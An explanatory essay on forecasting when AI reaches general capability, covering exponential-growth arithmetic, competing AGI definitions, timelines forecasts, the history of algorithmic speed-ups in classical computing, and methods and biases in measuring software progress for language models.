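# Exponential software progress and the unknown distance to general AI capability

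## Growth rates, distances and arrival dates

AI systems improve partly because companies buy more and better chips, and partly because researchers find better algorithms, data and training methods, which get more out of the same chips. This second kind of improvement is called software progress. By most estimates, it reduces the computation needed for a given level of performance several-fold every year. If AI software keeps improving by a steady factor each year, when will AI reach general capability, meaning the ability to do nearly all the cognitive work that people can do?

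Predicting when AI will reach general capability requires knowing both how fast software is improving and how far it still has to go, just as predicting a train's arrival time requires knowing both its speed and the distance left. For AI, the distance is harder to find out than the growth rate.

### Exponential growth and its units

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. At 5% annual interest, for example, $100 becomes $105 after one year and $110.25 after two. The balance doubles in about 14 years, and this doubling time is the same whatever the starting amount. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal multiplications, so 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 are evenly spaced. Exponential growth therefore appears as a straight line, which is easy to extend beyond the data.

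The most famous of them is Moore's law, which Intel's *Moore's Law* (2023) describes as a doubling of the transistors on a chip every two years with little rise in cost. Gordon Moore drew the original trend line through five data points in 1965, when he ran research at Fairchild Semiconductor, according to the Computer History Museum's page *1965*. EEJournal notes that his vertical axis was logarithmic, with each step a doubling. He first expected the count to double every year, but in 1975 he slowed that to every two years, a rate that lasted. The museum's page *2015* lists 2,300 transistors on an Intel chip from 1971 and 8 billion on an Nvidia chip from 2015, or almost 22 doublings in 44 years.

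The basic unit of AI computation is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers, such as 2.5 × 4.1. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is fifty times the level above which the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities".

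A model's capabilities are harder to measure. They are usually tested with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. ARC-AGI-3, for instance, tests a model in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so the model has to work out the goal. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on this benchmark with the standard test setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests.

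### What counts as general capability

Nobody can count general capability the way Moore counted components, so a predicted date for reaching it means little without a stated threshold. People usually call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they define that term differently. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, has compiled a list of definitions that she calls very incomplete, and it includes two different ones from OpenAI.

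Two thresholds in current use show how widely definitions of general AI vary. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) sets the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten domains, including reasoning, memory and perception. Its tests are adapted from those psychologists use on people. The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from a small forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, includes a much higher bar among its milestones: an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. A well-educated adult cannot do the work of a tax lawyer, a structural engineer and a virologist, but a system that met the higher bar could do all three jobs as well as the best people in each field.

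Wording can shift a forecast by decades. The AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI academics whose median date for AGI was 2047 under one definition and 2116 under another.

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that for him personally it had. AGI Society points out that neither specified a definition or a test. Benchmark scores do not provide one either, since ARC Prize, which runs ARC-AGI-3, warns against reading a near-perfect score as proof of AGI.

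Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?* quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying in 2024 that he no longer thinks of AGI as a moment in time and expects people to disagree even about the year. He may well be right, because systems could pass one person's threshold for AGI years before another's. A forecaster can still pick one threshold and estimate when systems will cross it.

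### The arrival formula

Suppose a quantity stands at level L today and doubles every T months. After t months it has doubled t/T times, so it stands at L × 2^(t/T). Set that equal to the goal level and solve for t:

**time left = doubling time × log₂(goal level / present level)**

The logarithm to base 2 is simply the number of doublings still to come.

In a hypothetical example, a system scores 50 on a scale, the goal is 3,200, and the score doubles every six months. The goal is 64 times the present score, or six doublings away, so the system reaches it in three years. If the doubling time is actually a year, the wait is six years. If instead the goal is 32,000, ten times higher than assumed, that adds only 3.3 doublings, or about 20 months at the original rate.

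An error in the growth rate multiplies the whole estimate of the time remaining, while an error in the goal's position affects it only logarithmically. Being wrong about the goal by a factor of a thousand shifts the arrival date by ten doublings, or five years at the six-month doubling time used here. This helps forecasters who know roughly where the goal is. It helps less if they could be wrong by a factor of a billion billion, which would shift the date by thirty years, and it doesn't help if the goal is not on the scale at all.

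Moore's own forecast is the best case for the formula. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) put the cheapest design of the day at 50 components per circuit and projected 65,000 by 1975, an increase by a factor of 1,300, or 10.3 doublings at one a year. His target was a larger number of the components he was already counting. He also checked that they would fit. Existing methods could pack a quarter of a million components into a square inch, so 65,000 needed about a quarter of a square inch. The industry met the projection, and then doubling slowed to once every two years. If it had been that slow from the start, the same chip would have arrived in the mid-1980s.

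Forecasters now apply the same arithmetic to AI. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding, a much narrower milestone than general capability. They measure progress by coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds programmers up. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they extrapolate the uplift minus 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. Uplift minus 1 must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026, the milestone arrives in May 2028.

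The group's fuller model puts the goal at 32, and using that figure delays the arrival date by less than four months. Changing the present level makes a bigger difference. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for today's uplift, citing a study by METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do. Replacing 2 with 1.04 and keeping the other numbers the same moves the arrival date to the spring of 2030.

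### Scale, rate and position

Using the rate of software progress to predict when AI will reach general capability depends on a scale that stays valid up to that level, a rate that persists until then, and the position of general capability on the scale.

Moore's scale held because a chip with 65,000 components is the same sort of object as a chip with 50. Benchmarks cover a shorter range because they stop at 100% and contain only the tasks that somebody thought worth testing at the time. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng set out what AI could and could not do. The table omits question answering, programming and mathematics. Erdil thinks extrapolation works for tasks AI already does passably and fails for tasks it cannot yet do. He thinks this failure leads forecasters to underestimate progress, but it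 could also lead them to overestimate it if the tasks missing from benchmarks are harder than the ones included.

A growth rate lasts only as long as the inputs that drive it. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that limits on chip production, investment and energy will slow the trend, and expects AI's own help with AI research to speed it up. Such changes can affect arrival dates more than the current rate does. In that group's model, changing one parameter for whether successive doublings get easier could move the date of automated coding from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026).

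There is already some evidence that progress is accelerating. In autumn 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was progressing at about twice its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) attribute a 1.7-fold speed-up to AI itself. Even the most aggressive of their August forecasts gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They now estimate a 35 to 65% chance that an AI will pass the expert threshold before 2028.

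Growth rates are much better documented than the distance to general AI capability. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, doubling every 5.2 months. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5× a year, and chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year. These figures are based on records of existing models and chips, which other people can dispute in detail. Nobody has a comparable record of where general capability lies on any of these scales, because no one has observed a system reaching it under an agreed definition.

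*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) revised both a growth rate and a distance, on different kinds of evidence. The forecast uses the time horizon, roughly the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5, mainly because of new measurements. Kokotajlo also lowered the time horizon he thought automated coding would require, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his new doubling time, that change alone moves his forecast about six months earlier.

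It may have been a good judgement call, and the AI Futures Project has never claimed it was more than that. The group described the starting point of its method as extending the trend and then guessing at the goal. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues thought it unclear whether any finite time horizon would mark the goal, a major reason they turned to coding uplift.

### Efficiency, capability and nearness

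Talk of "exponential AI progress" often runs together three claims that need different evidence.

One claim is that software efficiency grows exponentially, meaning that the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance falls by a steady factor each year. The best guess in Epoch AI's newsletter is a factor of ten, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The fixed level has to be one that some model has already reached, since otherwise there would be no training compute to compare.

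The claim that capability grows exponentially makes sense only on a scale where "twice as capable" means something. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, doubts that anyone has such a scale. He compares the problem to temperature, where 2°C is not twice as hot as 1°C because the zero of the Celsius scale is a convention. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI fits to the results of many models on many benchmarks, also has a conventional zero. Frontier scores on the index have risen linearly, by 14 points a year since September 2024, while time horizons have grown exponentially.

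Lewis regards the two charts as essentially the same picture with different axes, and the arithmetic supports this fairly well. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that 5 points roughly matched one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year is a doubling every 4.3 months, which is between Kokotajlo's estimate and Lifland's. Exponential growth in efficiency does not settle which axis is the right one. If every tenfold gain in efficiency adds the same number of points to an index, the index rises only linearly while efficiency grows exponentially.

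The claim that general capability is near is about the remaining distance, so it can be true in a field that improves slowly and false in one that doubles every few months. Someone who accepts both exponentials still has to put a number on the goal before they can use the formula to calculate a date.

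## How fast algorithms and programming have improved in ordinary computing

Computer scientists measured software progress long before anyone trained a large language model. They timed programs on tasks with a fixed goal, such as factoring a large number or scheduling a factory. The algorithmic speed-up on a fixed problem is the old program's running time divided by the new program's. Both programs run on the same machine, so none of the speed-up comes from hardware. If the old program takes 100 seconds and the new one takes 5, the speed-up is 20.

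### Old programs on new machines

The best-known figure comes from linear programming, which means finding the best plan when the goal and the limits are all weighted sums. A factory might use it to find the most profitable mix of products, given its machine hours and steel supply. PCAST's *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by the US president's science advisers, cites an example from Martin Grötschel, an optimisation expert. A production-planning model that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003. Faster processors contributed a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms roughly 43,000.

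The 82-year figure is an extrapolation. *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming* (Bixby, 2017) describes what appears to be the test behind it. In November 2002 Robert Bixby, a developer of commercial solvers, ran the 1988 version of the solver CPLEX on a 2 GHz Pentium 4, and it took 29.8 days to finish. On the same machine, the 1997 version took 1.5 hours and the 2003 version 59.1 seconds, a speed-up of 43,500 over the 1988 version. Multiplying 29.8 days by 1,000, to account for the slower computers of 1988, gives 82 years.

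That result is for one model, and averages over many models depend heavily on how the tester calculates them. Bixby also ran successive versions of CPLEX on 1,852 real integer programs, which are linear programs where some quantities must be whole numbers, such as the number of planes an airline flies. Multiplying the speed-ups from each version to the next between 1991 and 2007 gives a factor of 29,530. *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020* (Koch, Berthold and colleagues, 2022) cites Andrea Lodi's direct comparison of the first and last of these versions on almost as many problems, where the average speed-up was 67.9.

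The time limit probably explains much of the gap. Each run stopped after 30,000 seconds, and the 1991 version solved only 15% of the problems within that limit. A problem that would have taken it a year was therefore counted as taking about eight hours.

Koch and colleagues then compared the fastest solver for each problem from around 2001 with the fastest from 2020. Hardware had become about 20 times faster. Algorithms had become about 9 times faster for linear programs and 50 times faster for integer programs, or roughly 12% and 22% a year. These averages leave out 149 integer programs that no old solver could finish in 24 hours but new solvers can, because a speedup ratio can't be calculated without an old solving time. No available solver could solve one very large linear program, published in January 2008, until April 2009, when a run succeeded after 139 days. A later machine with modern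 software took 16.5 hours.

The linear-programming record also shows the risk of extrapolation. Grötschel's model became about twice as fast to solve every year for fifteen years. Extending that rate from 2001 to 2020 would have predicted a speed-up by a factor of about half a million, but Koch and colleagues measured a factor of nine. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the first rate comes from a showcase model and the second figure is an average, but Bixby himself reported little progress in linear-programming algorithms after 2004.

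### Six domains, and the trouble with dividing the credit

Katja Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) looked for the same pattern more widely. She wrote the survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wanted to know how fast an AI might improve once its intelligence depended on software. She counted chess and Go as one domain.

| Domain | Rate of improvement | Part played by algorithms |
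|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability | 5–15% a year in competitions | Nearly all, since the test machines barely changed |
| Chess | About 50 rating points a year over four decades | About half, on noisy estimates |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year over three decades | About half |
| Factoring | Record number grew by 5.5 digits a year | Unclear, since computing time also grew about 10,000-fold |
| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
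| Integer programming | Speed roughly doubled each year | All, since the tests used the same hardware |
| Machine learning | Steeply diminishing gains in percentage accuracy | Not separated |

Overall, she found that algorithms had contributed 50 to 100% as much as hardware. She called the survey a collection of first glances, and the quality of the evidence varies widely. The physics figures, for example, come from a document written to argue for more simulation funding.

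The most detailed data are for satisfiability solvers. These programs take a logical formula whose variables are true or false and look for values that make the formula true, or show that none exist. Among 189 industrial and handcrafted problems that appeared in consecutive competitions, solving times fell by 13% a year between 2007 and 2009 and by 36% a year between 2009 and 2011. Over two years, solving times barely improved for some problems and fell to a tiny fraction of their former level for others. They improved by 24% a year for problems that had taken over 100 seconds and by 9% a year for those that had taken less than one second.

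Machine learning is the part of Grace's paper that has dated most. She quotes Ernest Davis, a computer scientist, who thought that vision and language software tended to level off well below human ability and then improve extremely slowly. She also quotes Yann LeCun on a 2012 image-recognition contest in which Geoffrey Hinton's team cut the error rate to 15% when everyone else had 25%. By 2017 AI Impacts, which hosts a summary of the paper, was warning readers that the field had moved faster since. The plateau Davis described showed the limits of the methods then in use, and those methods later changed.

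A split between hardware and software also assumes that their contributions can be separated. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested this with 200 satisfiability problems and a limit of 900 seconds for each. On a computer from 1999, the best solver from 1996 to 2003 finished 73 problems. Moving the old solvers to a 2019 computer raised the best result to 93, while running solvers from 2016 to 2019 on the 1999 computer raised it to 106. The best new solver on the new computer finished 195.

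Hardware alone therefore added 20 problems, software alone added 33, and the two together added 122. More than half of the gain appeared only when both changed, so it can't be divided neatly into hardware and software percentages. Programmers write solvers for the memory and processors they have. In *Why Does Hardware Grow Like Algorithms*, the economist Robin Hanson also suggests that there may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, and that faster computers let people try more of them. If so, a slowdown in hardware would eventually slow progress in algorithms too.

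### Steps, floors and problem size

Famous examples are poor samples of algorithmic progress. Grace thought Grötschel's model had very likely been picked to show a large speed-up, and she trusted competitions more than histories compiled afterwards. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, point out that the head of a solver company, who had an incentive to show progress, designed and analysed the best-known integer-programming benchmark.

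Sherry and Thompson's *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021) surveyed 57 textbooks and more than 1,137 research papers to avoid hand-picking cases. They found 113 algorithm families, each a group of methods that solve the same problem exactly. They counted an algorithm as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the input size, n, than before.

By that measure, the speed-up depends on the problem size, n, so a rate of algorithmic progress is incomplete without one. A simple sorting method needs about n² steps, and a better one about n × log₂ n. The better method is about 100 times faster for a thousand items and 50,000 times faster for a million. Sherry and Thompson estimate that the median algorithm family improved by 6% a year for inputs of a thousand, 15% for a million and 28% for a billion. At those sizes, 18%, 30% and 43% of families improved faster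 than hardware.

Just under half of the families showed little or no improvement even on large inputs, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, so the median is a poor guide to either group. The largest gains came mostly from replacing a method whose steps grew exponentially with one whose steps grew as a power of n.

Progress within a family also comes in jumps. The average family had only 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm. For example, one problem with uses in genetics is to find the run of adjacent numbers in a list that has the largest sum. The first method, from 1977, took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. Within two years researchers had cut this to n² and then to n log n, and in 1982 they cut it to n. For a list of a million numbers, that is a trillionfold reduction in five years. No further improvement of this kind is possible, because any program has to read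 every number at least once.

Sorting by comparison has a similar lower limit. A list of n items can start in n! different orders, and each comparison has two possible outcomes, so a program needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons to distinguish the orders. That is close to n log₂ n, which merge sort already achieves. Smooth curves for whole fields can hide such limits on individual problems. Hernandez and Brown attribute the steady progress in solver benchmarks partly to averaging over many problems of different difficulty.

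Some supposed lower limits on running time are unproven assumptions. For almost thirty years, computer scientists relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that certain problems cannot be solved much faster than in exponential time. According to *30-letnia hipoteza do kosza?* (Kowal, 2026), an article on the Polish technology site Chip, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that its AI had refuted the hypothesis.

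An algorithm that takes fewer steps on paper may not run faster. Sherry and Thompson mention a matrix-multiplication algorithm from 1990 that, as far as they know, nobody has ever implemented, because its hidden constant factors are so large. They found this problem to be rare across the algorithm families whose steps they could reconstruct. A more famous example is the ellipsoid method for linear programming, which is proven to run in polynomial time. According to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023), no implementation of it has performed satisfactorily in practice. The simplex method, invented in the 1940s, came without such a guarantee, but Sophie Huiberts, who studies it, told Quanta Magazine that nobody had ever seen it run slowly (*Researchers Discover the Optimal Way to Optimize*, 2025).

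In November 2026 OpenAI's AI produced a strongly polynomial algorithm for linear programming. Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* describes finding such an algorithm as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. The number of arithmetic steps a strongly polynomial algorithm takes depends on how many variables and constraints there are, not on how many digits the numbers have. The algorithm is a major theoretical advance, but whether it belongs in a table of speed-ups depends on how its speed compares with that of existing solvers, which already handle models with millions of variables.

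### The slow case of compilers

A compiler translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and a good one rearranges the work so that the program runs faster. In 1998 the computer scientist Todd Proebsting observed, deliberately echoing Moore's law, that advances in compilers double the speed of typical programs every 18 years.

*On Proebsting's Law* (Scott, 2001) tested the claim by running standard benchmark programs with the compiler's optimisation switched on and off. Optimisation made everyday programs 3.3 times faster on average and scientific programs 8.1 times faster. Spread over the 45 years since research on optimising compilers began, those gains come to 2.8% and 4.9% a year, while hardware was improving by 60% a year. The test may understate the gains because it compares two settings of a modern compiler, and the "off" setting still does some optimising, but the error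 would have to be enormous to bring compilers near hardware's rate of improvement.

Proebsting drew a practical conclusion: researchers should worry less about making programs faster and more about making programmers more productive.

### Programming as work

Fred Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *No Silver Bullet* (1986) that large gains in programming productivity would be hard to find. He distinguished two kinds of difficulty in writing software. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools, such as a clumsy language or a long wait for each test run. Essential difficulty lies in deciding what the program should do and designing parts that fit together. This is hard because large programs are complex, they have to conform to other systems and human institutions, their users keep asking for changes, and no single diagram shows the whole structure.

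Brooks thought the big advances of the past had removed accidental difficulty. High-level languages, which let a programmer write a formula in place of a string of machine instructions, had by most accounts raised productivity at least fivefold. But that kind of gain uses itself up. If accidental difficulty takes a share *a* of a programmer's time, then removing all of it speeds the work up by a factor of

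**1 / (1 − a)**

If accidental work takes half the time, eliminating it would only double productivity. A tenfold gain is possible only if accidental work takes at least nine-tenths of the time, and Brooks did not believe it still did. He concluded that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade. He was unimpressed by artificial intelligence as a candidate because he thought the hard part of programming was deciding what to express in code, rather than writing the code.

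Early measurements of AI coding tools seemed to support Brooks's argument. In 2025 METR ran a trial with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly assigned whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%.

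That trial tested the tools of early 2025, and its result did not hold for long. In February 2026 METR reported that returning developers from the first trial finished tasks in about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits in about 4% less. Both estimates were compatible with no effect. METR thought both probably understated the time saved, because some developers would no longer take part if it meant working without AI, and others did not submit the tasks they most wanted to use AI for.

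A 4% saving corresponds to an uplift of 1.04, Kokotajlo's rough lower bound. His median of 2 is a judgement, and the 2025 trial is a good reason for caution about such judgements, since its developers got even the direction of the effect wrong. Both figures are far below ten, and Brooks's prediction has so far held on the evidence of measured productivity.

His reasoning has held up less well than his prediction. He assumed that a person would always do the essential part, which limits how much work any tool can save. If an AI also does some of the design, *a* in the formula becomes the share of all the work that the AI does, and essential difficulty does not keep that share below nine-tenths. Devising new algorithms is among the most purely conceptual work in software, and AI now does it. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) describes major AI-driven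 results in every area of mathematics, many on questions that Kalai had posed or studied.

Mathematical problems come with an exact statement and a way to check the answer, but a hospital that wants a new booking system has neither. Much of the essential difficulty is finding out what the staff need. The uplift of 20 in Kokotajlo's forecast would require people to spend only a twentieth of the time they would have spent without AI, including the time spent explaining what they want and checking what they get.

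## How software progress in AI is measured

A sorting program is finished when the list is in order, so researchers can run two programs on the same list and compare their times. Training a language model has no such end point, because more training usually improves the model. Researchers therefore choose a level of performance and compare how much training compute different methods need to reach it.

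### Compute-equivalent gain and effective compute

A graph can show software progress by plotting capability against training compute, with compute on a logarithmic scale. In a made-up example, an old method scores 40 with 10²³ FLOP, 50 with 10²⁴ and 60 with 10²⁵, which gives a straight rising line. A new method needs a fifth as much compute for any given score, so it reaches 50 with 2 × 10²³ FLOP. The new method's line has the same slope but lies further to the left.

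The horizontal distance between the lines is the compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which a new method cuts the training compute needed to match an older method's performance. Here it is 5. The gain is defined only relative to that older method, called the reference algorithm. The vertical distance is the performance the new method adds for the same compute. With 10²⁴ FLOP, it raises the score from 50 to 57.

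The old method would need 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to score 57. This figure is the new method's effective compute, which is its training compute multiplied by its compute-equivalent gain. OpenAI compares measuring effective compute to adjusting dollars for inflation, since a given amount of compute could accomplish more in 2019 than in 2012.

A horizontal distance does not depend on how anyone numbers the vertical axis. Someone who doubts, as Lewis does, that one model can be "twice as capable" as another can still agree that one model matched another with a fifth of the compute.

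This way of measuring progress has two weaknesses. First, the lines may not be parallel, in which case the gain depends on how much compute a company uses. Second, some gains come from distillation, which means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the compute needed to match the larger model but does not let a company surpass it with the same compute.

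Published estimates come either as yearly factors or as doubling times. The conversion is:

**doubling time in months = 12 / log₂(yearly factor)**

A rate of 3× a year is a doubling every 7.6 months, and 10× a year is a doubling every 3.6 months.

### Early measurements in computer vision

Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* compared the computation needed to train AlexNet, the program with which Hinton's team won the 2012 image-recognition contest, with what later designs needed to match it. They trained each design until it reached AlexNet's accuracy, with the right label among its top five guesses for 79.1% of images. AlexNet needed about 2.7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. EfficientNet, a design from 2019, needed 44 times less. Efficiency had therefore doubled every 16 months, or grown by about 1.7× a year.

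The figure of 44 depends on some small choices. AlexNet's training made 90 passes through the images, but the model had reached 99.6% of its final accuracy after 62. If training had stopped there, the figure would have been 30. Hernandez and Brown also smoothed the schedule that controls how quickly a network adjusts during training. This hardly affected final accuracy, but it often raised the measured efficiency by a factor of two to four. Progress was faster in translation, where a 2017 model matched a 2014 one with 61 times less compute.

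Hernandez and Brown suspected that the 44-fold fall in training compute understated progress in image recognition. No earlier program had reached AlexNet's accuracy, so nobody could measure how much compute AlexNet itself had saved. They thought that first-time achievements like this might account for a further factor of 100 or more.

Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, whose study Epoch AI summarises, criticised the choice of a single target. Old methods can reach an easy target with a little more compute but might need an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard one, so software's apparent contribution grows with the difficulty of the target, from little to nearly everything. Moving the target could change the estimated rate about tenfold. They fitted one statistical model to about a hundred vision programs instead, and found that better algorithms were equivalent to doubling the compute budget every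 nine months. Their 95% confidence interval, from 4 to 25 months, includes Hernandez and Brown's estimate of 16 months.

### An eight-month doubling for language models

The most widely used estimate of software progress in language models comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered perplexity scores, which measure how badly a model predicts the next word, for more than 400 models on three standard collections of text. For 231 of the models, released between 2012 and 2023, they also had the release date, the model's size and the amount of training text. They used at most three models from each paper, so that near-copies would not count as independent evidence.

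They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its size and its training data:

**L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β**

L is the error in predicting text. N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), and D is the amount of training text. E is the error that would remain however large the model and the dataset were. The other letters are constants that set how quickly the error falls as N and D grow.

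This equation does not account for better software, so Ho and colleagues added time. They replaced N with N × e^(g₁t) and D with D × e^(g₂t), where t is the number of years since a reference date. A later model then counts as if it had more parameters and more training text. They estimated the growth rates g₁ and g₂ from the data. Because training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, the two rates add, and these gains double effective compute every ln 2 / (g₁ + g₂) years.

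Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the equation. They tested each one by leaving out a data point and predicting it from the rest. Their preferred version gave a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 to 14.3. That is 2.7× per year, usually rounded to 3×, with an interval from about 1.8× to 6.3×.

Parker Whitfill later found a bug in their code. According to Epoch AI, the bug did not change the numbers very much, but an interval recalculated with updated data runs from 1.5× to 64× a year. The upper limit rose tenfold, while the central estimate did not change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives the older range, citing a 2024 study for an improvement of roughly 2 to 6× a year.

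The same equation can measure the gain from a single invention. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, had a compute-equivalent gain of 7.2 over earlier designs, with an interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

Their overall rate, compounded from 2014 to 2023, implies a compute saving of about 22,000×. They warned against taking this literally, since no comparison in their data shows a saving of even 10,000×. They also saw no compelling evidence that modern methods would let an extremely small model match a much larger old one.

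### Companies choose how much compute to use

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) compares this kind of estimate to how economists measure productivity. Economists add up the growth that labour and capital can explain and attribute the rest to productivity. Similarly, AI researchers estimate how much of the improvement came from extra compute and attribute the rest to software. If they underestimate compute's contribution, they overestimate software's by the same amount.

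*Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how that could happen. Ho and colleagues' equation makes software quality depend only on the date, which implies that all labs have equally good methods in any given year. But some labs are ahead, and labs know how good their methods are when they decide how much to spend. A lab with poor methods may buy more data to keep up with a lab whose methods are good enough that it doesn't need a huge dataset. Big datasets then seem less useful than they are, because the labs using them have worse software, and the equation attributes too much of the improvement to the passage of time. If the labs with the best methods also have the most data, the estimate of software progress is too low instead.

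Whitfill could not say for certain which effect dominates, but he pointed to a discrepancy in β, the constant for how quickly error falls with more data. It is about 0.37 in experiments that hold the method fixed, but about 0.04 in Ho and colleagues' fit. The estimated growth rate has β in its denominator, so a β that is nine times too small makes progress look nine times too fast. If that correction applied to the whole estimate, the doubling time would rise from 8.4 months to more than six years, and software would improve by only about 12% a year.

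He called this a first-pass argument, and the two values of β could differ for many other reasons. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of the models in their data. His simulation supports a more cautious claim. When the true rate was 45% a year, a moderate correlation between data and software quality produced estimates of 16.5% or 93%, depending on the direction of the correlation. The size of these errors depends on how much he assumed labs differ, but the bias is clearly large enough to matter.

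Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, addressed part of the problem by allowing for differences between developers. They used 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Their regression splits each score into contributions from training compute, the release period, the developer and the individual model. Software progress shared across developers came to a factor of 7.5 between the first and last periods, whose midpoints are about 20 months apart, or roughly 3.5× a year.

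This is close to the 2024 estimate, which is some evidence that Whitfill's ninefold correction is too large. Still, Microsoft got about 60 times as much from its compute as the small developers did on average, equal to almost four years of progress at 3× a year. Even within one company, models at the 90th percentile used their compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. A fixed adjustment for each developer cannot account for variation within a company, or for a company that improves faster than its rivals, so some of the bias may remain.

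### Lines through models of equal capability

A more direct method, which requires no equation for how models learn, is to pick a capability level, find the first model to reach it, and then find each later model that reached it with less training compute than any before it. Researchers plot these models' training compute on a logarithmic scale against time. The points form a falling line whose slope is the rate of progress.

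Aaron Scher did this for models released between 2023 and 2025 in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took compute estimates from Epoch AI and capability scores from the Intelligence Index, the testing firm Artificial Analysis's average of several benchmarks. He estimated a separate slope for each capability level. The median was 16× a year, and an average using weights he chose was about 60×. He expected 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×.

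Some of the slopes are implausibly steep. At an index score of 45, the line implies that the compute required falls by a factor of 30,000 a year. The line begins with Grok 3, which was trained with a huge amount of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less. Anthropic had obviously not made years of progress in a week; Grok 3 had used much more compute than that score required. Epoch AI gives a similar example, in which GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. At that rate, the compute required would fall by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, in a year.

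One critic thought Scher's result came mainly from Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose makers had used more compute to make up for inefficient methods. When Scher removed both models, his weighted average fell from 57× to 44× but the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. The median is the better figure to use, since dropping two models lowered the average by almost a quarter.

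Estimates of progress also depend on which companies are included. Mertens and colleagues looked for the smallest model that could reach a fixed, fairly low score on MMLU-Pro. Over the period they studied, the compute required fell by a factor of 50 among major developers, but by a factor of nearly 8,000 when they included small developers.

Scher measured what he calls catch-up progress, which is how quickly others can match something a model has already done. Followers know that the goal is achievable, and they can train on the leading model's outputs. A company trying to do something new has neither advantage. Catch-up rates are therefore a good guide to how fast an existing capability will spread, but they are probably higher than the rate at which software advances the frontier.

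### A single scale for many benchmarks

Both methods need a measure of capability that lasts for years, but models soon reach the top score on any one benchmark. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI uses the same method for its Epoch Capabilities Index but numbers the scale differently.

They gave every model a capability C, and every benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is:

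**score = σ(α(C − D))**

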